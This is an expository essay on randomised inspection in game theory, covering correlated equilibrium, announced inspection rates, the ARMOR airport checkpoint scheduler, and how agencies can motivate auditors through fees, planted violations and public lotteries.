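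On this account, the 0.2 in the standard example is the probability that the firm assigns to a check, and the 1/6 is the probability that the inspector assigns to a violation. The inspector may have decided weeks ago whether to check. But it is not obvious why the firm should believe 0.2 rather than, say, 0.6.

Aumann proves that the pattern of players' actions must be a correlated equilibrium under two assumptions. The first is that each player maximises expected utility given what they know, and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The second is that the players share a common prior, so they would agree on all probabilities if they had the same information. A correlated equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions under which no player who knows only their own action could gain by switching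 to another. In many games it allows patterns that no Nash equilibrium can produce.

In the standard example it allows only one. Let $x_1$ be the probability that the inspector checks and the firm complies, $x_2$ that the inspector checks and the firm violates, $x_3$ that the inspector does not check and the firm violates, and $x_4$ that the inspector does not check and the firm complies. For each player to be content with each action,

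- an inspector who checks needs $10x_2 \ge 2x_1$
- an inspector who stays at home needs $2x_4 \ge 10x_3$
- a firm that complies needs $40x_1 \ge 10x_4$
- a firm that violates needs $10x_3 \ge 40x_2$.

Together these give

$$x_1 \ge \tfrac14x_4 \ge \tfrac54x_3 \ge 5x_2 \ge x_1,$$

so every inequality must be an equality. Since the probabilities add up to 1, they are 1/6, 1/30, 2/15 and 2/3. The inspector checks with probability 0.2, the firm violates with probability 1/6, and the two events are independent. Aumann's assumptions therefore lead to the mixed equilibrium without anyone randomising.

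In the dispute between Harsanyi and the Bayesians Kadane and Larkey, Aumann agrees with Kadane and Larkey that game theory should be consistent with Bayesian decision theory. But he objects that they overlooked how a rational player must consider how others reason about him, and so wrongly concluded that Bayesian theory implies nothing about the players' beliefs.

Aumann's own conclusion relies heavily on the common prior. He defends it by arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, but he admits that without a common prior the theory rules out very little. He gives a zero-sum game in which both players expect to gain 3, although one player's gain has to be the other's loss. In the standard example, a firm may be convinced that nobody will ever check, while the inspector is convinced that the firm always complies.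 The firm then violates, the inspector does not inspect, and each maximises expected utility given its beliefs. Something like this seems quite possible when a regulator is new and firms have no record to judge it by.

Even with a common prior, Aumann finds mixed equilibria "quite special and rather unnatural". They require players to act as if each knew exactly what the others believed about his own actions. An inspector would have to know, for example, that the firm puts the chance of a check at 0.2, and agencies seldom know what firms believe that precisely.

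### Shares of a population

Osborne describes another way to read a mixed equilibrium, in which each role has a large population of possible players and one is drawn at random from each population whenever the game is played. The results are the same whether everyone in a population chooses an action with probability $p$ or a fraction $p$ always choose it and the rest never do. In matching pennies, half of each population could always choose heads and the other half always choose tails.

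In the standard example, one inspector in five could check every firm they meet while the rest check none, and one firm in six could always violate. If inspectors and firms meet at random, every firm faces a 0.2 chance of a check. Lang and Wambach's insurers have much the same effect on their customers, since some audit every claim and others audit none.

Inspectors who check do as well as those who don't, so none has a reason to change. If the share who check rose from one fifth to a quarter, firms would comply, checking would no longer be worthwhile, and some inspectors would stop. This adjustment takes time because firms must first notice that checks have become more common, and inspectors must then notice that violations have become rarer. The share who check might therefore overshoot one fifth instead of settling there.

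Osborne's account also depends on random matching. If an agency assigned the same inspector to a firm every year, the firm would learn from one year without a check which kind of inspector it had, and could safely violate from then on. To prevent this, the agency would have to rotate its inspectors in a way firms could not predict. It might therefore need to randomise the assignments, even though the inspectors would no longer need to randomise their checks.

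### Whose uncertainty matters

For Zollman, choosing a mixed strategy means choosing to be uncertain about one's own action. On this view, an inspector who checks a firm because the cost is low that day has not used a mixed strategy, even if the visit looks random to the firm.

A firm may also be able to foresee a check that was chosen at random, or one that the inspector cannot foresee. Suppose head office draws a list of sites by lot and emails it out a fortnight early, and a firm gets hold of a copy. Or suppose head office chooses sites for reasons it does not share with its inspectors. The inspectors are then unsure where they will go next week, but a firm with a friend at head office may know. Only the firm's uncertainty deters violations, so "unpredictable" here means that the firm cannot foresee the check, whether or not anyone chose it by chance.

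A leak matters only if the person who learns of the decision can use it. Aumann illustrates this with a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, and their payoffs depend on whether the sum is odd or even. One player decides by a private coin toss, and a second player sees the result. This is still an equilibrium, because knowing one number doesn't help the second player while the third player's number is unknown. An inspection usually involves only two sides, so a firm that saw the inspector's coin toss could use the result.

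These accounts are of limited use as advice to an audit body. Purification gives the inspector a reason not to randomise. With costs between 1 and 3, an inspector who follows the cutoff has an expected loss of about 2.33. If the inspector ignored the cost and checked at random with probability 0.212, firms would face the same rate of checks and behave the same way, but the inspector's expected loss would rise to about 2.50 because random selection would sometimes pick expensive checks and miss cheap ones. The accounts based on beliefs and on populations give no reason to prefer any particular method of choosing. They imply only that firms should put the chance of a check at 0.2 or slightly more.

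### When firms can see the private reason

Reasons for checking or not checking are often hard to keep private. An agency publishes its budget, its inspectors take holidays, and people waiting in a backlog of cases learn that it exists. Some reasons are facts about the firm itself. If an inspector tends to skip a plant because it is a long drive away, the plant's managers know the distance too.

Suppose the inspector's cost depends on workload, again between 1 and 3, and the inspector checks whenever this cost is below 1.42. Firms now learn whether the workload is in the lighter or heavier half of its range. In heavy periods the inspector never checks, so every firm violates. In light periods the inspector checks with probability 0.42, which is more than enough to make every firm comply. The violation rate rises from 12% to 50%, and the inspector's expected loss rises from 2.3 to about 10.3.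 The overall rate of checks is still 21%, so an agency that looked only at its annual rate would not detect the problem.

An inspector who realised this would change the rule. If firms could see the exact cost $c$, and the inspector knew that they could, then in equilibrium firms would violate at a rate of $c/12$. The inspector would check with a probability of about 0.21 whatever the cost, and would always be indifferent between checking and not checking. So the original problem returns once the inspector's reason is no longer private. The inspector's average loss also rises from 2.33 to 3.33, because the inspector can no longer secretly choose to check when the cost is low.

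A random number drawn on the morning of a visit is harder to predict than workload, because a firm can study patterns in budgets and backlogs. But a decision made without the number would be just as good if the inspector could keep it equally secret. The inspector has a strict reason to randomise deliberately if the firm might discover how the inspector decides. Reny and Robson (2004) combine this possibility with Harsanyi's private information in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*.

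## Announcing an inspection rate in advance

An inspector who worries that firms will work out how often checks happen can announce the inspection rate in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, gave only the inspector this option, because the other side has already promised to follow the rules and can't openly threaten to break that promise.

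Economists call a game of this kind a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 adapted a model of competing producers so that one of them moved first. The first mover is the leader and the other player is the follower. Avenhaus and colleagues describe in their handbook survey how an inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and committing to it. The commitment is necessary because firms have no reason to respond to a rate that the inspector is free to ignore.

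### The best rate to announce

Suppose the inspector in the standard example announces a probability $p$ of checking and cannot go back on it. The firm violates if $p$ is below 0.2 and complies if $p$ is above 0.2, so the inspector's expected utility is

$$L(p) = \begin{cases} -20+10p & \text{if } p < 0.2\\ -2p & \text{if } p > 0.2.\end{cases}$$

| Announced rate | Firm's response | Inspector's expected utility |
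|---|---|---|
| 0 (never check) | Violates | −20 |
| 0.1 | Violates | −19 |
| 0.19 | Violates | −18.1 |
| 0.21 | Complies | −0.42 |
| 0.3 | Complies | −0.6 |
| 1 (always check) | Complies | −2 |

The best announcement is a rate just above 0.2, which gives the inspector an expected loss of about 0.4. In the equilibrium without commitment, the inspector checks equally often but has an expected loss of 3.33. The firm's expected utility is 0 in both cases, so the inspector gains without making the firm worse off.

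An inspector could get some of this gain without randomising. Committing to check every time reduces the loss from 3.33 to 2, and randomising reduces it further to 0.4.

At a rate of exactly 0.2, the firm is indifferent between complying and violating, but the inspector loses 0.4 if it complies and 18 if it violates. Maschler assumed that an indifferent firm would choose the response that is better for the inspector. Von Stengel sets out a later argument that does not need this assumption. If the firm did anything other than comply, the inspector could raise the announced rate slightly and make compliance strictly better for the firm. The only stable outcome is therefore that the inspector announces a rate of 0.2 and the firm complies.

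In practice, an inspector would want a wider margin, because nobody knows exactly how much a firm stands to gain. An inspector who announces a rate 0.01 too high loses 0.02, while one who announces a rate 0.01 too low loses almost 18. With a rate of 0.3, the inspector loses only 0.6 and deters any firm whose gain from an unchecked violation is below about 17.

Commitment also keeps the firm compliant when checks become more expensive. Raising the cost of checking a compliant firm from 2 to 4 then only increases the inspector's loss from 0.4 to 0.8. Without commitment, the same change increases the violation rate from 1/6 to 2/7.

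### Why the random policy is strictly best

Never checking gives the inspector an expected utility of −20 and always checking gives −2, so the average with weights 0.79 and 0.21 is −16.22. Announcing a rate of 0.21 gives −0.42, because the firm's violation rate falls from 1 to 0 as the announced rate passes 0.2. The averaging argument takes the violation rate as fixed, so this result does not contradict it. The inspector still maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

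The averaging argument still applies to the choice of announcement. Announcing a rate of 0.21 is a definite action, and the inspector gains nothing by choosing between announcements at random. Suppose the inspector instead drew lots and announced "always" with probability 0.21 or "never" with probability 0.79. Checks would be just as frequent, but the firm would know the result before acting, and the inspector's expected utility would be −16.22. The inspector therefore has to make the draw after the firm has acted, or keep the result secret until then.

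Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides with a verifiable probability whether to inspect. Its main advantage over the private reasons in Harsanyi's account is that an outsider can test the wheel and compare its results with the inspector's visits. If the cost of a check varies uniformly between 1 and 3, an inspector could instead commit to checking whenever the cost is below 1.4. This gives an inspection rate of 0.2, the same as the wheel's, but the average check costs only 1.2, so the inspector's expected loss is 0.24 instead of 0.4. The cutoff rule is better than the wheel if firms trust the inspector to follow it. But nobody else can see the inspector's costs, so an inspector who skipped cheap checks would be hard to expose.

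Random checks are also part of the best binding policy in some richer models. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) considers a principal who tells an agent what to do and can inspect at a cost, but cannot pay or fine the agent. If the principal can commit fully, the best policy leaves the most efficient agents uninspected and excludes the least efficient. The principal inspects those in between with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, and rewards them if an inspection shows they reported truthfully.

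### The temptation to skip a check

The inspector strictly prefers the random policy to every alternative before the draw, but once the draw calls for a check, the inspector strictly prefers not to carry it out. The firm has complied, so a check would find nothing and lower the inspector's payoff by 2. Von Stengel notes that an inspector without the power to commit would respond to a compliant firm by not inspecting. In the equilibrium without commitment, one firm in six violates, which is just enough to make a check worthwhile. The announced policy removes those violations, so the inspector no longer has an immediate reason to check.

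An inspector using Γ-maximin might also regret the result of a draw, but only because that rule departs from expected utility. Here the conflict arises for an inspector who maximises expected utility. The inspector also has a clear reason to obey the draw, since the firm complies only because it expects the inspector to obey it.

The inspector is always tempted to check too little, because each skipped check saves 2 straight away, whereas firms may take years to notice that checks have become rarer. When the draw calls for no check, the inspector has no reason to disobey it. An inspector who announces a rate of 0.25 can skip up to one in five of the drawn checks before the true rate falls below 0.2, while one who announces 0.21 can skip only one in 21. If firms expect the inspector to skip checks from the start, they will ignore the announcement, and the game returns to the mixed equilibrium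 with its loss of 3.33. An announcement therefore needs something to enforce it, such as an outside body that records which checks were due.

Inspectors do not always gain by committing in advance. Leshem, in *Commitment versus Flexibility*, studies enforcement when either the enforcer or the offender may move first. Avenhaus and colleagues had dismissed the case where the offender moves first, on the grounds that an offender cannot credibly commit to breaking the law. Leshem questions this and analyses a game in which the enforcer sees the violation before choosing how to respond, as with a building put up without a permit, which is visible and hard to undo.

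If the inspector in the standard example could see the firm's choice first, the inspector would check every violation, getting −10 instead of −20. The firm would comply, the inspector would not inspect, and both would get 0. This is slightly better for the inspector than the best announcement, and it requires no randomising or promise. But it doesn't work for the many safety violations that are invisible without an inspection.

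### Checks that miss violations

So far, a check has always uncovered a violation. Suppose instead that it does so with probability $d$, and that a firm whose violation goes unnoticed keeps its gain of 10. If the inspector checks with probability $p$, the chance of catching a violation is $pd$, and a violation is worth

$$10(1-pd)-40pd = 10-50pd$$

to the firm. The firm complies only if $pd$ is above 0.2, so the announced rate must exceed $0.2/d$.

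| Chance that a check finds a violation | Rate needed to deter | Inspector's expected loss at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | Above 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Above 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | Above 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 or less | No rate is high enough | – |

If $d$ is below 0.2, even inspecting every time does not deter violations. At $d = 0.15$, a firm that expects an inspection every time still gains 2.5 on average by violating. The inspector then needs a better check or a heavier penalty. At $d = 0.1$, for example, inspecting every time deters the firm only if a caught violation costs it more than 90, instead of 40.

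The formula also helps the inspector choose between quick and thorough checks. If checking a compliant firm costs $c$, deterrence costs the inspector about $0.2c/d$, so the best check has the lowest ratio of cost to detection probability. Deterrence costs 0.67 with a check that costs 3 and finds 90% of violations, and 0.8 with one that costs 2 and finds half of them. The more expensive check is therefore better, and the inspector carries it out less often.

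False alarms raise the required rate further. Suppose a check wrongly accuses a compliant firm with probability $f$, and the firm then pays the full penalty of 40. Compliance is now worth $-40pf$, so the firm complies only if

$$p > \frac{0.2}{d-0.8f}.$$

With $d = 0.8$, the rate must exceed 0.263 instead of 0.25 if $f = 0.05$, and 0.3125 if $f = 0.2$. The required rate rises because a firm has less reason to follow the rules if it may pay the penalty anyway. *Inspector Leadership* (2009) points out that avoiding false alarms is in both players' interest, which is one reason to doubt models that treat inspection as a pure contest.

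Announcing the procedure in advance can lead the inspected party to act legally all the time, which does not happen in the simultaneous game when false alarms lower payoffs. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the inspected party what the safeguards procedures are, and find that under reasonable assumptions the party then complies with the agreed rules.

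### When firms might discover the policy

*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, by Reny and Robson, examines a case between a secret policy and an announced one. Each player thinks the opponent may have found out their mixed strategy, and the probability they give to this is private information. Reny and Robson prove that this approach can approximate almost any regular equilibrium of a two-person game. In the approximation, almost every player has a single best strategy, as in Harsanyi's account, but that strategy may itself be a mixture. They show that some deliberate randomising must occur whenever the best responses in the equilibrium form a cycle, as they do in an inspection game.

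A simplified calculation shows why. Let $t$ be the probability that the firm has discovered the inspector's policy and will respond to it. Otherwise the firm knows nothing and violates with probability 1/6, so the inspector's expected loss is 3.33 under every policy. If the firm has discovered the policy, the loss is $L(p)$, and a rate just above 0.2 is best. Averaged over both cases, this rate reduces the expected loss by about $1.6t$ compared with always checking and by about $19.6t$ compared with never checking. An inspector who sees even a small chance of discovery therefore has a strict reason to randomise, even without announcing the policy.

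Some inspectors may still do best without randomising. If uninformed firms violate with probability 0.17, slightly more than 1/6, an inspector who puts the chance of discovery below about 2% does best by always checking. If they violate with probability 0.16, an inspector does best by never checking only if the chance of discovery is below about 1 in 1,200. The second limit is much lower because discovery harms an inspector who never checks far more. Firms may therefore face some inspectors who randomise and others who don't, without knowing which they have. Reny and Robson accordingly interpret a mixed strategy as partly deliberate randomising and partly the opponent's uncertainty about which randomisation the player will use.

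This reasoning applies only if the firm learns the probability of a check but not the result of each draw. A firm that knew the result would violate whenever no check was due, and the inspector's expected utility would be $-20+18p$. This is highest when $p$ is 1, so an inspector who expects results to leak should always check.

The inspector is also less tempted to skip a check here than under a binding announcement. At the equilibrium violation rate of 1/6, skipping a drawn check gains the inspector only $2t$ on average, because the firm has probably not discovered the policy and may be violating. With a 5% chance of discovery ($t = 0.05$), the gain is 0.1, compared with 2 under a binding announcement.

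### Random checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program based on a Stackelberg game to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes the program, called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). From November 2007 the police also used it to assign dog patrols to terminals. According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police had previously run one checkpoint all day and moved it through a fixed sequence of roads that eventually repeated, so anyone who watched for long enough could predict the next location.

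In ARMOR's model, the police are the leader and choose a probability for each possible arrangement of checkpoints. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not the arrangement for a particular day, and then chooses a road or decides not to attack. The attacker may be one of several types, such as a terrorist or a smuggler, and the police know only how likely each type is.

An algorithm called DOBSS finds the best probabilities. Let $x_i$ be the probability of arrangement $i$, and let $w_l$ be the probability of attacker type $l$. Let $y^l_j$ be 1 if that type chooses attack $j$ and 0 otherwise. If $R^l_{ij}$ and $C^l_{ij}$ are the resulting payoffs to the police and the attacker, DOBSS maximises

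$$\sum_l w_l\sum_{i,j} R^l_{ij}\,x_i\,y^l_j$$

subject to the condition, for every type $l$ and attack $j$, that

$$0 \le a^l - \sum_i C^l_{ij}x_i \le (1-y^l_j)M,$$

where $M$ is a very large number. The left-hand inequality means that no attack gives type $l$ more than $a^l$. For the attack that this type chooses, the right-hand side is 0, so the attack must give exactly $a^l$ and is therefore a best response. For every other attack, $M$ is so large that the right-hand inequality has no effect. A change of variables then removes the products of $x$ and $y$, which lets standard software solve the problem.

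The algorithm considers only definite actions by the attacker. The averaging argument justifies this shortcut, because the attacker chooses after the police have fixed their probabilities.

DOBSS also treats each attacker type separately. Older methods combine the types into one attacker with a separate action for every combination of choices, so four types with eight possible attacks each would produce 4,096 actions. In tests on a week of dog patrols, where the police had 784 possible arrangements, DOBSS handled four attacker types within 80 seconds, while the older method could not handle more than two within 20 minutes.

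After finding the probabilities, ARMOR draws a schedule from them. Pita and colleagues give an example with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, where A and B matter much more than C. The program might choose A and B with probability 0.7, A and C with 0.15, and B and C with 0.15. A and B would then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time. C would have one 30% of the time, so an attacker who chose it could still meet a checkpoint.

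Police can override the draw by forcing or forbidding a checkpoint, for example after a tip-off. Frequent overrides could shift the probabilities away from those calculated, so the program warns officers who forbid a very likely arrangement or force a very unlikely one. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that officers rarely used this option, but that including it helped win their acceptance. Officers probably also had less reason to depart from the draw than the inspector in the standard example, because ARMOR allocates a fixed number of officers and the draw decides where they work, not whether they work.

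The evidence that ARMOR improved security is mixed. In simulations, three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a better expected outcome than six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability (1.37 against −1.47 on one Friday, for example). However, an optimal schedule cannot do worse than a uniform one in the model for which it is optimal, so only the size of the gap is informative. The gap also depends on payoffs that security experts estimated. Taylor and colleagues found that quadrupling the police's loss from a successful attack changed the schedules little or not at all. They also dropped the assumption, similar to Maschler's, that an indifferent attacker does what suits the police, and the results changed little.

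Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, seven stops at checkpoints uncovered firearms, which Taylor and colleagues call encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints, or how many people stayed away because of them. The police also had a larger budget by then and ran several checkpoints instead of one, so they might have found more weapons even with the old fixed sequence. Switching ARMOR on and off to measure its effect would have been impractical and possibly unethical.

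The model also assumes that attackers know the probabilities, but the police do not announce them, and attackers may find it difficult to infer them by watching. During one shift that Pita and colleagues followed for two weeks, officers used one checkpoint less than 5% of the time in the first week and about 24% in the second. A firm in the standard example would have the same difficulty. If the true rate of checks were 0.25, a firm that watched for 20 periods would see three or fewer checks about 23% of the time. It might then conclude that the rate was below 0.2 and violate. An inspector who relies on firms to learn the rate by watching therefore needs a larger margin above 0.2 than one who can announce the rate and prove it.

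## Making auditors carry out the inspections that are drawn

An announced inspection rate deters firms only if somebody carries out the checks that are drawn, but a check on a compliant firm costs 2 and finds nothing. The agency that sets the rate usually employs auditors to do the checks, and they may not care whether firms comply. The agency therefore has to make auditors better off carrying out a drawn check than skipping it.

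### Paying auditors

Suppose the agency pays the auditor a bonus for each violation found, and the auditor cares only about this bonus and the cost of 2 per visit. With a bonus of 40, a visit is worthwhile only if at least one firm in 20 violates. If every firm complied, the auditor would stop visiting and firms would start to violate again. A larger bonus reduces the violation rate but never to zero. With a bonus of 200, the rate is one in 100.

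In theory, a large bonus costs the agency no more than a small one. Auditors still check a fifth of firms, and the bonus multiplied by the violation rate is always 2, so the agency pays 0.4 per firm on average. But an auditor who can earn 200 for finding one violation has a good reason to invent one.

Bonuses also give auditors a reason to want violations to continue. *Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law can lead to more violations when the inspector moves first. The standard example shows one way this could happen. If an auditor with a bonus of 40 could choose the announced rate, any rate above 0.2 would earn nothing, because all firms would comply. At a rate just below 0.2, every firm would violate, and the auditor would earn almost 0.2 × 38 = 7.6 per firm.

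Even if the agency sets the policy, bonuses can lead auditors to the wrong firms. *Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) gives the example of a tax authority that wants to maximise revenue. Its best policy is to audit firms that report less than a certain income, often enough that none of them understates it, and to ignore the rest. Cheating firms then report exactly the threshold and escape audit, so audits never find anything. Auditors paid a share of the evasion they uncovered would turn to the firms at the threshold, while auditors paid nothing extra would not bother to audit.

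Di Porto and his co-authors then studied INPS, the Italian agency that checks whether firms have paid their labour taxes. Its records were consistent with auditors trying to catch as many cheating firms as possible. They estimate that enforcing the threshold policy centrally would raise revenue by only about 5%, partly because INPS was already collecting more than 80% of the theoretical maximum. Because the audits were not random, the estimate relies on their model to infer how much firms hide. A safety regulator might lose more by leaving the choice to auditors, since it can't undo an accident the way a tax office can recover unpaid tax.

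It is better to pay auditors for completing the checks that are drawn than for finding violations. In the standard example, a penalty above 2 for skipping a drawn check makes carrying it out strictly better for the auditor, even if every firm complies. A fee of slightly more than 2 for each completed check has the same effect. At an inspection rate just above 0.2, the fees cost the agency about 0.4 per firm, the same as bonuses for finding violations, but with the fees no firm violates.

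The penalty works only if somebody notices the skipped checks. It has to be above 10 if supervisors review one drawn check in five, and above 40 if they review one in 20. Supervisors are also tempted to skip their reviews, because they find nothing when auditors do their work.

Technology can make skipped visits easier to detect. In Punjab, Pakistan, the government gave health inspectors a smartphone app that recorded the time and place of their reports on rural clinics and sent the data to senior officials. In *Data and Policy Decisions*, Callen, Gulzar and colleagues found that inspections had risen by 104% after six months. After a year the increase was only 43.8% and no longer statistically significant, and there was no clear evidence that the extra inspections had improved staff attendance. A record that an inspector went to a clinic is also weak evidence that they inspected it carefully.

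### Delegating to a separate body

An agency could also hand the checks to a body that gains nothing by skipping them. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can make binding promises only about the totals in its income tax audits, because the public cannot verify how it divides the audit budget among taxpayers. These promises can achieve what full commitment would if the government appoints a manager to run the audits and bases the manager's pay on the same totals, but not if it runs the audits itself.

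Delegation can help because a contract can give the head of an inspectorate different aims from the government's. Suppose the inspectorate receives a budget for 21 visits per 100 firms and must return any money it does not spend. Skipping a visit then saves it nothing, and a small reward for completing all 21 visits gives its head a strict reason to complete them.

Auditing can become more expensive when the principal cannot commit to it. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies a principal who hires an agent whose production costs may be high or low. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. The principal audits more often than one who could commit, and asks a high-cost agent to produce more than would be best if the cost were known. In the standard example, by contrast, the lack of commitment barely changes the rate of checks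 but increases violations.

*Mediated audits* uses chance to control what the principal learns. The agent reports to a mediator, who selects a contract at random, and the principal sees the contract but not the report. This can help because a principal who knew that an audit would find nothing would have no reason to carry it out.

Totals are a weak basis for supervising individual visits. An inspectorate could make all 21 of its visits to firms near its office. If half the firms are nearby, they face an inspection rate of 0.42, while the distant firms face no checks and can break the rules without being caught. Di Porto and colleagues point out that a single auditor among many has a negligible effect on the totals, so totals are also a poor incentive for a large staff. The head of the inspectorate still has to make sure that individual auditors carry out their checks.

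Firms may also try to bribe the auditors. *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarree, 2006) finds that if firms can compromise an auditor's independence fairly easily, the auditor can be useless even when the penalties for fraud are very stiff.

Ortner and Chassang (2017) argue in *Making Corruption Harder* that an agency can sometimes make bribery harder by randomising its monitors' incentives. Suppose an auditor in the standard example earns 25 for reporting a violation. A firm that has been caught can offer the auditor 25 to stay silent. The firm then keeps its gain of 10 and ends up with −15 instead of −40, so the inspection rate needed to deter violations doubles to 0.4.

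Now suppose the agency secretly tosses a coin for each auditor to decide whether the reward is 25 or nothing. A token bribe works half the time and leaves the firm with −15 on average. A bribe of 25 always works but also leaves the firm with −15. The agency gets the same deterrence with half the average reward. It has a strict reason to randomise because the firm has to choose its bribe without knowing the result of the toss. Ortner and Chassang add that whether random incentives are best depends on what the firm and the monitor already know privately.

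### Testing auditors with planted violations

Even an honest record of visits doesn't show whether the auditor looked properly. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If Ann pays Bob for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting no mismatch, he can make that report without counting the money. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie but no reason to count either.

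In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he reports none. Bob therefore has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

An agency could test auditors in the same way by planting violations at some of the firms it has drawn. Suppose it plants one with probability $s$, and pays the auditor $2.5/(1-s)$ for correctly reporting no violation and $2.5/s$ for correctly reporting a planted one. An auditor who carries out the check earns 5 on average, or 3 after the cost of 2. One who guesses without checking earns 2.5 on average, whichever report they send, so checking is strictly better. The payments in Rahman's numerical example leave the monitor exactly indifferent, but raising them all by the same percentage gives a strict incentive to check.

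| Share of drawn checks with a planted violation | Pay for correctly reporting none | Pay for correctly reporting a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 3.13 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 2.63 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.53 | 250 |

If an agency plants fewer violations, it must pay larger rewards for finding them, and Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have an upper limit. For example, an agency that could pay at most 50 per report would have to plant a violation in at least one in 20 of the drawn checks.

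If the agency followed these rules literally, an auditor who reported a genuine violation would earn nothing, because the agency had not planted it. But the auditor can't tell genuine violations from planted ones, so he may still do better by reporting whatever he finds. If the agency plants violations in one check in 20, reporting pays better than hiding unless genuine violations are more than 19 times as common as planted ones. The agency could also pay for genuine violations once it had confirmed them.

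Tests of this kind are common. Rahman describes how the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to airport X-ray screens and sends testers through security with hidden weapons. Some police forces have dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

The tests can do harm, though. In a more formal version of Rahman's example, the principal occasionally tells a worker to shirk so that the monitor has something to find, and loses the worker's output. Rahman suggests using a harmless signal instead, such as changing the colour of the worker's socks. A safety agency could plant a wrong date in a maintenance log, but auditors might then learn to look for wrong dates and little else.

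Collusion is a more serious problem. A firm that knows about the planted violation can tell the auditor, who then has no need to inspect. Rahman gives a payment scheme under which the worker has no incentive to volunteer this information, but says that nothing can stop the monitor from buying it when there is only one worker.

Auditors might also take shortcuts that no test can detect. Rahman argues that these are harmless if, whatever the firms do, they produce reports statistically indistinguishable from those of a full inspection, because they then detect violations equally well.

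An agency may not need to plant anything if the quantity auditors measure varies on its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under this system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit.

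The experiment covered 473 factories, and about half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules. Under these rules, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated some of the readings on unannounced visits, and auditors knew there was a 20% chance of this. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

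Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Better auditors do not seem to explain the improvement in reporting, because auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, although other evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues regard the repeated readings as a good substitute for Rahman's planted changes, since pollution itself varies somewhat at random.

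### Draws that outsiders can verify

Skipped checks are easier to punish if outsiders know which checks the draw selected. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audits of their federal funds by public lottery, with the press and political parties invited to watch. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's inspection body uses random selection to choose some of the industrial sites it visits. Some US states audit elections by comparing a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. Colorado's procedure works roughly as follows:

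1. Officials record how many ballots each batch contains and where it is stored, and fix the machine results that they will test.
2. At a public meeting, people take turns rolling ten-sided dice until they have a 20-digit number.
3. A published formula combines this number with 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, and turns each result into the position of a ballot on the list.
4. Officials retrieve these ballots and compare them with the machine results.

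Fixing the list before the dice roll stops people from moving suspicious ballots out of the sample. Anyone who knows the 20-digit number can repeat the calculation and see which ballots officials should have examined.

If an agency chose firms this way and published its visits, outsiders could compare the firms chosen with the firms visited and see every missed visit. A penalty slightly above 2 would then be enough. However, the agency would lose the savings from choosing cheap checks.

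### Convincing a sceptic

Election officials could choose the ballots themselves, but supporters of the losing candidate might not trust the choice. Joseph Kadane and Teddy Seidenfeld discuss a similar problem in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective* (1990), a paper on experimental design that distinguishes experiments to learn from experiments to prove. Icard explains that an experiment to prove is meant to convince a third party, such as a government agency, which usually knows how the researcher assigned the treatments. The third party may look for a flaw in any non-random design or reject all such designs. The researcher's method of assignment then affects the outcome, so the averaging argument no longer rules out a strict reason to randomise.

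Zollman illustrates this with a scientist, Ann, whose colleague Bob suspects her of placing patients in whichever group makes her treatment look good. Ann can reassure him by giving up control of the assignment. She could do this without using chance, for example by giving the treatment to every second patient. But if Bob accepted several methods, Ann could try them all and use the one that favoured her treatment. Scientists avoid this problem by agreeing on one method in advance, and they have settled on randomisation. Zollman adds that Kadane and Seidenfeld give ethical reasons for preferring a different convention.

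In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Abhijit Banerjee and co-authors model an experimenter who has to satisfy an audience with a range of prior beliefs. The earlier case of two sites shows why this can favour a draw. Suppose one member of an oversight board thinks the violation is at site A with probability 0.7, while another thinks the probability is only 0.2. The second member then gives a visit to site A only a 0.2 chance of finding the violation, and the first gives a visit to site B only a 0.3 chance. Both agree that choosing the site with a fair coin gives a 0.5 chance, as it did under Γ-maximin. Here, though, the range of probabilities comes from disagreement on the board, and the inspector may be quite sure where the violation is.

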